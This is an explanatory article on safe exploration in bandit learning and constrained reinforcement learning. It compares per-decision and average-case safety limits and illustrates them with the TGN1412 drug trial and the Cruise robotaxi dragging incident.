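# Safe exploration in clinical dosing and automated driving: why each decision gets its own probability limit

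## Learning from decisions that can do harm

Safe exploration is the problem, studied in machine learning and statistics, of how a system can learn from the results of its own decisions without doing unacceptable harm while it learns. The system, which researchers call the learner, may be a computer program or a written procedure that doctors follow during a drug trial. How well each option works is unknown at first, and the learner finds out by trying them. On a news website, a bad try means that a reader ignores a headline, but in a drug trial it can poison a patient, and on the road it can cause a crash.

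Much of the theory uses a simple mathematical setting, the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. According to Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), however, the original application was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would produce useful data with as little harm to patients as possible.

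### The learning loop

In every round, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes the result. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) describes this loop for drug dosing. The situation, or context, is a list of patient measurements such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation and laboratory results. The action is a dose on a scale from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the largest dose). The learner then observes two numbers, a reward that measures the treatment's benefit and a cost that measures its harm, in this case toxicity. The cost must not exceed a threshold, τ (tau).

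A patient with severe inflammation may benefit greatly from a high dose, but if the patient also has poor kidney function, the toxicity will be greater too, and a smaller dose may be better. The model therefore treats benefit and harm separately. If it used a single score that subtracted harm from benefit, a large enough benefit could offset any harm.

The cost can be binary. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) uses the example of a trial in which the patient either suffers an adverse event or does not. The learner then has to find out the probability of that event for a given patient and dose, and τ is the upper limit on that probability. For an automated car, the context would be the traffic scene, the action would be a manoeuvre or a speed, the reward would be progress along the route, and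 the cost would be some measure of how close the car came to a collision.

In all these cases, the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. A doctor who gives a patient the low dose never finds out what the high dose would have done to that patient on that day.

### Why the learner must try things

A learner that always picks the action with the best average result so far is called greedy, and it can settle permanently on a worse action. Suppose drug A helps 60% of patients, drug B helps 40%, and the learner starts by trying each drug on one patient. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the patient on A doesn't improve and the patient on B does. A's average is then zero, and B's average can fall but never reach zero, so the learner prescribes B, the worse drug, to every later patient.

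*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains why more data will not free the learner from this trap. The trap requires a "decoy", a false account of the rewards that makes an inferior action look best but is correct about that action's own reward. In the example, the decoy is the belief that A helps only 10% of patients while B helps 40%. Each further patient given B confirms the 40% figure, which is true, but the false 10% figure is never tested because no one receives A.

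Exploration is therefore necessary, which means choosing an action partly for the information it will bring. Choosing the action that looks best on present evidence is called exploitation. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the risk of exploration may fall on the wrong people, because the current user bears it while later users get most of the benefit.

Exploring is not always the better choice. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy learner can succeed when the contexts are varied enough and a simple linear formula connects them to the rewards. The number of decisions still to come also matters. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) compares how the two kinds of learner lose reward. A learner that explores loses some throughout, whereas a greedy one loses heavily only in the runs where it gets stuck. When few decisions remain, the greedy learner can lose less overall.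 An early drug trial, with its few patients, is closer to that situation than a website with millions of visitors, although the trial's findings will also guide the treatment of patients outside it.

### Regret, confidence intervals and optimism

To compare learners, researchers measure regret: the reward a learner loses, relative to the best permitted actions, because it had to learn. Let m be the average reward of the best permitted action, and let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the average rewards of the actions that the learner chose in rounds 1, 2 and so on. After T rounds the regret is

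R(T) = (m − μ₁) + (m − μ₂) + … + (m − μ_T).

When contexts differ from round to round, m does too. The word "permitted" is needed because Hu and colleagues, like Dragazis and Pacchiano, compare the learner with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities but must obey the same safety rule. Without that rule, a learner would score worse for declining a dangerous dose that happened to work well.

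If a learner keeps choosing a worse action, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The usual way to get there relies on confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with a stated high probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins's textbook takes the average reward of an action after n tries and goes up and down from it by the confidence radius

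r = √(2 ln T / n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Four times as many tries halve the radius. For a fixed number of tries, the true average lies outside the interval with probability at most 2/T⁴, which is a very strict standard and makes for wide intervals.

Under the rule of optimism, the learner then assumes every action is as good as its interval allows and picks the one with the highest upper end. An action can have a high upper end because its results are good or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to choose it. The best-known version, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), tries each action once and follows this rule from then on. With K actions, its regret grows roughly in proportion to √(K T ln T), much more slowly than T.

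A hypothetical trial of three doses shows how the optimistic rule works and what it lacks. The trial will have 1,000 patients, and its toxicity threshold is 30%. Doctors have treated 550 patients, most of them with the low dose, and now use the rule to choose doses for the rest.

| Dose | Patients so far | Patients who improved | Interval for the true share who improve | Toxic reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
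| Low | 300 | 120 (40%) | 19% to 61% | 9 (3%) |
| Middle | 200 | 110 (55%) | 29% to 81% | 20 (10%) |
| High | 50 | 22 (44%) | 0% to 97% | 18 (36%) |

A greedy learner would give the next patient the middle dose. The optimistic rule selects the high dose because its upper end, 97%, is the highest in the table. If the high dose keeps helping 44% of patients, the rule will select it for 50 patients in a row before its upper end drops below the middle dose's 81%. At the rate observed so far, 18 of those 50 patients will have a toxic reaction.

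If the shares in the table are the true ones, each of the 50 patients had a 44% chance of improving instead of 55%, so the regret is 50 × 0.11, or 5.5 improvements. The 18 toxic reactions are not counted, because regret measures only lost reward. A learner can therefore have a very low regret bound while repeatedly exceeding a limit on harm.

Dragazis and Pacchiano respond to this by keeping the learner optimistic about reward but making it pessimistic about harm, so it assumes that an action is as harmful as the data allow. With the same radius, this rule would permit only the low dose in the table, whose toxicity could be as high as 24%. It would not yet permit the middle dose because, although only 10% of its patients had a toxic reaction, the data still allow a true rate of 36%.

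Real dose-finding trials differ from this example. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes trials with 3 to 10 doses and very few patients. With 30 patients, ten on each dose, the radius in the formula is 82 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. Designers therefore add assumptions, chiefly that toxicity rises with the dose, so that results at one dose give information about the others.

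Many early cancer trials look for the maximum tolerated dose, which Aziz and colleagues define as the dose whose probability of toxicity is closest to a target, typically between 20% and 35%. Optimism, which means treating each option as if it were as good as the data allow, is hard to apply here because the ideal probability is neither the highest nor the lowest. Aziz and colleagues instead choose doses at random, giving each dose a chance equal to its current probability of being the maximum tolerated dose.

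### Decisions that stand alone and decisions that do not

In a bandit problem, the learner's action affects the reward and cost of the current round but not the situation that comes next. In a control problem, it also affects the next situation. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same distinction to separate contextual problems from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of control.

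A trial in which every patient receives one dose fits the bandit model well, because each dose gives the learner information but does not change the next patient's condition at enrolment. Repeated dosing of a single patient fits less well, since today's insulin changes tomorrow's blood sugar. Driving is the closest of the three to a control problem, because every time a car brakes or changes lane, it alters its own speed and position and the behaviour of nearby drivers, and so changes the situation it faces next.

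In a bandit problem, an action is safe if its immediate harm is acceptable. In a control problem, such an action can still leave no safe action to take next, as when a car enters fog too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover. Results about bandits therefore apply more directly to single doses than to driving manoeuvres.

Dragazis and Pacchiano name autonomous driving as one of their motivations, but their model is a bandit, and they tested it on synthetic data and records of ageing batteries. Their guarantees hold for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks, but their measure of regret compares the learner with the best permitted action in the situations that arose. Manoeuvring into a bad position would therefore not in itself add to a car's regret.

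### Harm while learning, and how to judge it

One could grade a learner only on its final prediction and ignore the reward it collects along the way. Slivkins's textbook covers this variant. It makes sense for a program that practises in a simulator, where a crash only wastes computer time.

In a clinical trial, each exploratory decision determines a patient's treatment. The simplest method in the textbook tries every action a fixed number of times, then uses only the one that did best. With two treatments and 1,000 patients, the formula for the length of this testing phase gives roughly 190 patients on each treatment before any result influences care. Aziz and colleagues reject this method for cancer drugs on ethical grounds, because patients on the highest doses would suffer severe toxicity and those on the lowest would receive ineffective treatment. They want a trial to find the right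 dose and also give it to as many participants as possible.

Even designs with an explicit safety goal can be riskiest at the start. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule that chooses among doses with acceptable estimated toxicity. But the rule first gives every dose once, as UCB1 does, so in a trial of six doses the sixth patient receives the highest dose regardless of what happened to the first five.

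*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) gives the learner an action that it can assume is safe before it has any data, such as the best existing treatment. The learner begins with small departures from that treatment and tries larger ones only as it gathers evidence that they are safe. Khezeli and Bitar quote a 2015 review by Villar, Bowden and Wason, which found that bandit theory had not yet been used in a clinical trial, although it seemed well suited to them. They suggest that a safety guarantee covering every stage of learning might help to change that.

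Safety can be judged over all of a learner's decisions together or for each decision separately. Shen and colleagues use an average-case criterion, which limits the average toxicity over all patients in the trial. Khezeli and Bitar constrain each decision, an approach the technical papers call "stage-wise". *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) does the same, with the stated aim of experimenting with therapies without harming any single patient. The mathematics guarantees slightly less than this, because the constraint applies to a patient's expected response and an unlucky patient may do worse.

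A trial can meet a limit on average risk and still include decisions that are unsafe for individual patients. Hu and colleagues observe that a limit on the population average lets low risk for one patient offset excessive risk for another. They rule this out by requiring that, once the learner has seen a patient, the expected cost of its decision for that patient not exceed τ. Dragazis and Pacchiano give the usual reason for such a rule in dosing and driving, which is that a single unsafe decision can be catastrophic.

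## When one wrong decision cannot be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophic" only for mistakes that are irreparable. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, use it the same way and point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

A failure is catastrophic when nobody can reverse the harm and no later gain compensates for it. In dosing and driving, the harm also falls on a particular person. A shop that loses money on a badly chosen price can earn it back from other customers, because all the money goes into the same account. But if a dose kills a volunteer in a drug trial, the lives the drug later saves do not compensate that volunteer.

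Many expensive errors do not have these features. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human overseer steps in when a program learning to play Atari video games is about to do something disastrous. The researchers had to choose events to treat as disasters, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, because a program can die millions of times while learning a game without doing any real harm. A robotaxi that breaks down and blocks traffic for an hour is costly, but a tow truck can clear the road.

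Crossing the threshold τ is also different from causing harm. A car that passes a cyclist at 1.4 metres when the minimum is 1.5 has broken its constraint without hurting anyone. Harm can also occur when the constraint is met. If τ is a 30% limit on the probability of a toxic reaction, a dose with a 5% probability meets it, but a patient who has the reaction may still die.

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who later treated participants in intensive care, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Six men received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight and two a placebo. The infusions began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart, and each lasted three to six minutes.

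The dose looked very cautious. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram a week for at least four weeks, and the men received one five-hundredth of that amount (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

The earliest symptom, a severe headache, came 50 minutes after an infusion. If the first infusion started at minute 0, the sixth started at minute 50, so six of the eight infusions had begun before any man could have reported feeling ill. At most two of those six were placebo, so at least four men had already received the drug. Attarwala adds that staff gave the drug to the last volunteer even though the first was showing symptoms.

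Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys, but all survived. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days, and one of them, a 20-year-old, had patches of dead tissue on the fingers of both hands and on all his toes. On a strict reading, his injury is the clearest catastrophic failure among the six cases, because dead tissue does not recover. Intensive care reversed much of the harm to the others, although five of the six men later had muscle pain, headaches and trouble concentrating.

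The schedule had eight decisions, one for each man, but the designers had in effect made a single decision for the whole group, which fixed the drug, the dose and the pace. A learner makes separate decisions only if it can use the result of one in the next, and here the infusions were ten minutes apart while the first symptom took at least fifty minutes to appear. Suntharalingam and colleagues were struck by how similarly all six men who received the drug reacted, which suggests that the danger came from a mistaken belief about the drug and had little to do with any one man's bad luck. A longer interval could have protected all of them except the first.

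Waiting for feedback helps only when the harm appears in time to act on it. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed liver toxicity, and the investigators took everyone off the drug. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage, and five people died.

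Repeated doses raise the same difficulty. In January 2016, a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, led to the death of one volunteer and put five others in hospital. According to *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*, the death came in the multiple-dose part of the trial, when a drug's build-up in the body may become apparent. A safety limit applied to each dose separately could miss such a build-up, so the whole course of treatment would have to count as one decision.

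After the death in Rennes, the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, published a count of phase I trials, the earliest stage of human testing, in *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016). About 14,700 of these trials had taken place in the EU since 2005, with 305,000 participants, and about 3,100 of them gave a drug to humans for the first time. The agency knew of only one other severe incident in that period, the TGN1412 trial. Two incidents in 3,100 first-in-human trials is about one in 1,550, and 12 people badly harmed out of 305,000 is about one in 25,000. Jan de Hoon, in a talk summarised in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, put the worldwide risk of a death possibly due to the drug at one in 500,000 participants.

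These averages are excellent, but regulators still rewrote their guidance after both incidents. All six men who received TGN1412 had organ failure. An average over thousands of trials mixes familiar kinds of drug with novel ones, so it is of little use for predicting the risk of the next novel one.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the next lane, and fled. A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran her over. Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultants Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which follows the taxi second by second.

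The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. After about a twentieth of a second, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

Opinions differ on whether the impact could have been avoided. Exponent's engineers thought that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman stresses that the taxi could have stopped in time, although by Exponent's calculation it would have had to brake at the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. The dragging is much less disputable, because the car had already stopped. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

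The car moved because of a rule that makes sense for most collisions. After an impact, the software estimated where the car had been hit and how severely. The car was to make an emergency stop if the collision was severe, and otherwise pull over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. Engineers call the end state a "minimal risk condition", a name Koopman considers misleading because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Still, a car stopped in a live lane at night can cause a second accident, so pulling over is probably right after a scraped door.

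Two errors made the rule disastrous that night. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors could barely detect her, and the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, which called for the milder response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but its digital map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The car stopped because her body was holding back a wheel and the software registered a fault in the car's motion. Without that, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

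A rule like this can do more good than harm in the long run, but if the car drives off with a person underneath, it may kill her, whereas staying put after a scrape only blocks a lane until someone checks. In a companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for remote staff to confirm it was safe to move would have prevented the dragging.

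As with the drug trials, the average had looked good. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. After finding the fault, Cruise estimated that the fault would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to recall papers released by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Ten million miles is about twice the distance the fleet had driven, so the company could have gone on for years without seeing the fault on the road.

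For a car, "one decision" could mean a single adjustment of steering or speed, but the pull-over lasted seven seconds and no one adjustment did the harm. It could also mean the engineers' decision to adopt the rule, which affected 950 vehicles according to NHTSA. The choice of manoeuvre is the most useful unit because the software chose between stopping and pulling over and could have chosen differently. However, a limit on the risk of each manoeuvre would have helped only if the risk estimate had included the chance that the impact had been misclassified. If the impact really had been on the side, pulling over would have been reasonable.

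Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just before it happens would prevent it. The dragging was locally avoidable, because the car only had to stay where it was. The TGN1412 reaction was not. Each infusion had ended long before the first symptom, so an overseer watching the men could have protected only those who had not yet received the drug.

### The assumption that errors are recoverable

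Most of learning theory leaves out mistakes that cannot be undone. Plaut and colleagues observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying everything, under the assumption that every mistake is recoverable.

In bandit problems, the assumption usually takes the form of a bound on rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no single action can add more than 1 to the regret. UCB1 starts by trying each of its K actions once, which adds at most K. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, these first trials add at most 0.001 to the average regret per round. The learner can therefore try every action to learn about it, with little effect on its average regret.

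Control problems need a further assumption, because a bad action can also lead to a state the learner cannot leave. Theorists usually suppose that the environment resets at the start of each episode, as a video game does, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds when a patient can die. Liaw and Plaut credit Moldovan and Abbeel, among others, with noticing the dependence on such assumptions in a 2012 paper on safe exploration.

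Plaut and colleagues respond by having the learner maximise the product of its payoffs instead of their sum, where the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. If a learner is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in one, its average payoff is 99.9%, but the product is zero however safe the other rounds are.

### Why one careless try can cost too much

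Liaw and Plaut keep the usual sum of rewards but remove the lower bound on each reward. They include harm in the reward, so their model has no separate cost and no threshold τ. In each round, the learner sees a situation x, a list of n measurements, and either abstains or acts. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Acting means following a policy it learned earlier, and gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

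The policy works well in familiar situations, which the model places at the origin. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. If two situations are a distance d apart, their rewards for acting differ by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. Abstaining is safe, but the learner never finds out what reward it would have received for acting.

Their first theorem concerns a learner that always acts in round 1, whatever it sees. The proof needs one bad example. Let the reward for acting be 1 − L‖x‖, so that it falls steadily with distance. The learner could have had 0 by abstaining, so its regret in the first round is at least

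0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖) = L‖x₁‖ − 1.

Regret in a round is never negative, so later rounds cannot reduce the total. The expected regret is therefore at least L times the average distance of a situation, minus 1. If that average is infinite, so is the expected regret.

An average can be infinite even though every distance is finite. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. A learner that acts blindly will usually lose little, but the rare losses are so large that they dominate the average no matter how many runs we include.

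Liaw and Plaut note that the proof also covers learners that first abstain for a fixed number of rounds, or that make the first try only with some fixed probability. A delay does not help if the learner then acts without checking how unfamiliar the situation is. Standard bandit algorithms that begin by trying every action once make those first tries without this check.

It is unclear how far this result applies to real trials and cars. An infinite average distance is a strong assumption. If the average is finite, the first try has a finite expected loss in this model. The theorem shows that the usual guarantee can fail completely when losses have no bound, but it does not estimate how likely or how large a loss will be in a hospital or on a road.

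### Where caution teaches nothing

Liaw and Plaut's second theorem shows that abstaining whenever a situation looks unfamiliar cannot always work either. Suppose there are T = 1,000 rounds, every situation lies at distance T from the familiar ones, and L = 1. A fair coin decides between two worlds. Acting always gives 1 in the good world and 1 − 1,000 = −999 in the bad one.

The learner cannot tell which world it is in until it acts. If it ever acts, there is an even chance that it is in the bad world and loses 999, so its expected regret is at least 499.5. If it never acts, there is an even chance that it is in the good world and has given up a reward of 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, so its expected regret is 500. A learner that sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't also has an expected regret of at least 499.5.

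Since these are averages over the two worlds, the regret must be at least that large in one of them. For larger T, the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round will shrink. The example is artificial in that the situations become stranger as the number of rounds increases, but a learner that meets only unfamiliar situations has no safe way to start.

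In the starker "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Liaw and Plaut take from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues, the learner must choose between two actions, one with unlimited reward and the other with unlimited harm. It has no way to tell them apart, so it can only guess. A doctor would face the same problem with two unlabelled vials, one a cure and the other a poison, and no way to test either except on the patient.

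No algorithm can solve this using only what it learns from its own trials. Some researchers assume that the learner knows the full safety constraint from the start. Others give it a known safe action, as Khezeli and Bitar do with an established treatment. According to Liaw and Plaut, methods of the second kind generally also assume that the violation in any one step is bounded and that the safe action meets the constraint by a known margin. The learner can then explore quite aggressively some of the time.

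### What a cautious learner can achieve

Liaw and Plaut rely instead on safe abstention and gradual change. Their algorithm draws a trusted region around familiar situations and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and records the results in each. It acts in a cube until the data show that acting there does harm on average, then abstains there permanently.

The radius of the trusted region is ln T, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. With L = 1 and one measurement per situation, a single mistake inside the region can cause a loss of at most about 7 in a run of 1,000 rounds. The algorithm can tolerate losses of that size while it learns.

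They prove that expected regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the reward lost by abstaining far from the origin, the bound grows as T^(2/3) with one measurement and as T^(11/12) with ten. With the dozens of measurements in a typical patient record, it would be almost proportional to T.

The algorithm's only precaution is to limit exploration to a trusted region. Inside that region, it treats every cube as safe until there is enough evidence of harm, an optimism that Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid when they estimate harm. It may therefore do harm several times in the same cube before it stops, so it does not make each decision safe with high probability.

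Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a deeper mismatch between their definition of catastrophe and harm that cannot be undone. In their model, an error is irreparable only relative to the number of rounds, T, so any given loss becomes negligible if T is large enough, and the trusted region widens accordingly. But a death is no less serious when a trial enrols more patients. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a model with inescapable "trap" states might capture such harm better.

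The assumption of gradual change is also doubtful. The TGN1412 team made a similar assumption when they used results from monkeys to predict the drug's effects in humans. Attarwala cites a later finding that the part of the receptor that the antibody binds to differed by up to 4% between the species, and lists this difference as a possible reason the drug was much more potent in humans. If such a small step can have so large an effect, L is far larger than anyone would have guessed, and the algorithm requires a value for L in advance. It also requires a correct reading of the situation, which the Cruise software did not have.

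Abstaining must also be safe. A stopped taxi can safely stay where it is, and a trial can safely leave its next healthy volunteer untreated. But a car at motorway speed cannot simply do nothing, and a patient with advanced cancer may die without treatment.

A learner that cannot judge a situation may still be able to ask someone who can. Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor and prove that, in general, the learner must either keep asking for ever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary problem, where catastrophes cannot happen, their algorithm's regret and its rate of questions both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the learner acts alone when a situation closely resembles one it has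 already asked about, and otherwise asks.

Asking for help works only if the learner waits for the answer. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but one of them recalled that it was already pulling over by then.

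## Safety measured as an average

To limit harm during learning, researchers most often use an average-case criterion. It requires the total or mean harm, over many decisions or many possible outcomes, to stay below a set level.

### Three average-case criteria

The standard model of safety in control problems is the constrained Markov decision process. The learner looks for a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. One run of the policy from start to finish, such as a car journey or a course of treatment, is an episode. If the decisions in an episode have costs c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_T, the episode's total cost is

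C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T,

and the policy must satisfy

E[C] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode could go, and d is the budget. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained learning of this general kind as the main formalism for safe exploration and introduced a set of simulated tasks to test it.

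Some tasks have no natural end. For these, the criterion limits the mean cost per decision in the long run:

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T must have an expected value of at most τ as T grows without limit.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, judge a learner by its running violation, which in terms of cost is

(c₁ − τ) + (c₂ − τ) + … + (c_T − τ).

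A decision below the threshold makes this sum smaller, so it can offset one above it. Their algorithm keeps track of the sum and imposes no penalty while it stays below zero. They prove that the violation grows at most roughly as √T, so the excess per decision shrinks towards zero. But a limit on the long-run mean does not limit any finite stretch of decisions. A thousand bad decisions at the start leave that mean unchanged if the learner can recover from them.

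The third criterion measures harm as lost reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% short of its usual revenue at any time. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the existing version, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on the average rewards of the versions the learner chooses. With α = 0.1, the requirement is

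μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_t ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀ in every round t.

The difference between the two sides works like a credit balance. If the existing version yields 0.5 per round, each round with it adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the balance, and a round that yields nothing subtracts 0.45. After 100 rounds with the existing version, the balance is 5, enough for 11 rounds that yield nothing. Wu and colleagues' algorithm tries the most promising version, as UCB1 does, if a pessimistic estimate of the balance would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it uses the existing version.

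*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to problems such as personalised advertising, where the situation changes from round to round. It proves that the extra regret caused by this caution stays below a fixed amount however long the learner runs.

On a website, those 11 rounds are 11 ignored headlines. By the same arithmetic, a learner in a trial whose established treatment helps half the patients could give 11 patients in a row a useless treatment once 100 had received the established one. Khezeli and Bitar tested Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm in a simulation where every decision was supposed to have an expected reward of at least 80% of the baseline. That algorithm broke the limit early in learning. Khezeli and Bitar's own algorithm kept to it in all 250 runs, though its regret grew faster at first.

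In a control problem, the fallback is less dependable because returning to the baseline policy may not add to the balance straight away, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out.

### Why averages are convenient

Expected costs add up in the same way as expected rewards. If R is an episode's total reward and λ (lambda) is any fixed number, then

E[R] − λE[C] = E[R − λC].

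A learner can therefore multiply the cost by a penalty weight λ, or Lagrange multiplier, subtract it from the reward at every step, and maximise the result with an ordinary algorithm not designed for safety. Wachi and colleagues say the criterion is popular partly because it works with existing methods in this way.

The weight again combines benefit and harm into a single score by subtracting harm from benefit, but the designer does not have to decide in advance how much benefit would offset a unit of harm. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm runs for a while, then raises the weight if the average missed its target and lowers it if the average met the target with room to spare. After a long safe period, the same harm therefore subtracts less from the score.

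*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) gives a theoretical basis for replacing constraints with weighted penalties. If some policy meets every constraint with some margin, the penalised problem with the best weights has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

However, the same value does not guarantee the right policy. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. From that point it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or go back. The robot can solve the problem by tossing a coin at every step to choose its move.

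No fixed weights lead the robot to this solution. Suppose a step in the middle earns 1 and a step in either region earns w. If w is less than 1, the robot never stays in a region, so it spends half its time in the middle and cannot spend a third in each region. If w is more than 1, it enters a region and never leaves. If w is 1, every policy earns the same score, so maximizing the score does not favor the right one. Unequal weights make the robot neglect one of the regions.

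Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weights while the robot works. The robot switches between policies, and its time in each region meets the requirement in the long run even if no single policy would. This is fine for a patrol, but if the requirement limited injuries, some periods would have too many and others fewer than the limit allows.

A designer could instead fix a very large penalty for failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that the designer would still not know how likely failure is. They also think it inappropriate to deduct the cost of an explosion from a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake.

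### Four things an average can run over

Two safety requirements can both limit "average cost" but protect different people if they average over different things. Suppose a trial measures toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and requires the mean to stay below 30. Each of these hypothetical cases meets the requirement.

| What the average runs over | Example | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in time | 50 patients get a dose with cost 10, and the next 25 get one with cost 60 | 26.7 |
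| People or situations | A dose has cost 10 for the three in four patients with healthy kidneys and 70 for the others | 25 |
| Chance in the outcome | One patient has an 80% chance of no harm and a 20% chance of cost 100 | 20 |
| The learner's own uncertainty | The learner thinks a dose's expected cost is 10 with probability 75% and 80 with probability 25% | 27.5 |

The constrained Markov decision process combines the first three. It sums over the decisions in an episode, then averages over the episode's possible starting situations and over chance. Hu and colleagues' rule for each patient removes the average over people but keeps the average over chance.

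Chance and uncertainty are easy to confuse because both are expressed as probabilities. With more data, the learner will find out whether the dose in the last row has an expected cost of 10 or 80, but no amount of data will change the 20% chance in the row above. When harm depends on chance, some patients usually escape it, whereas a mistaken belief about a dose endangers everyone who receives it, as in the TGN1412 trial.

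Wu and colleagues' main guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ′, where δ′ is the probability that the learner's confidence intervals are wrong. In a second version, only the expected reward, averaged over runs with right and wrong intervals, has to reach 90% of the baseline. With 1,000 rounds, they set δ′ to 0.001 and let the learner fall 9.91% short of the baseline, instead of 10%, when the intervals are right. That small improvement is enough to keep the overall average at 0.999 × 90.09%, or 90%, even if the learner earned nothing whenever the intervals were wrong.

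### A failure probability is also an expected value

It would be a mistake to think that average-case criteria use expected values and limits on probability do not. Let F be 1 if a failure happens and 0 if it does not. Then

E[F] = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure).

Geibel and Wysotzki prove the corresponding result for control problems. In their model, an episode ends when the process enters an error state, for example when the level in a tank leaves its permitted range. They assign a penalty of 1 to entering an error state and 0 to everything else. An episode's total penalty is then 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of an error. If the process could continue and fail again, the expected total would be the expected number of failures, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one failure.

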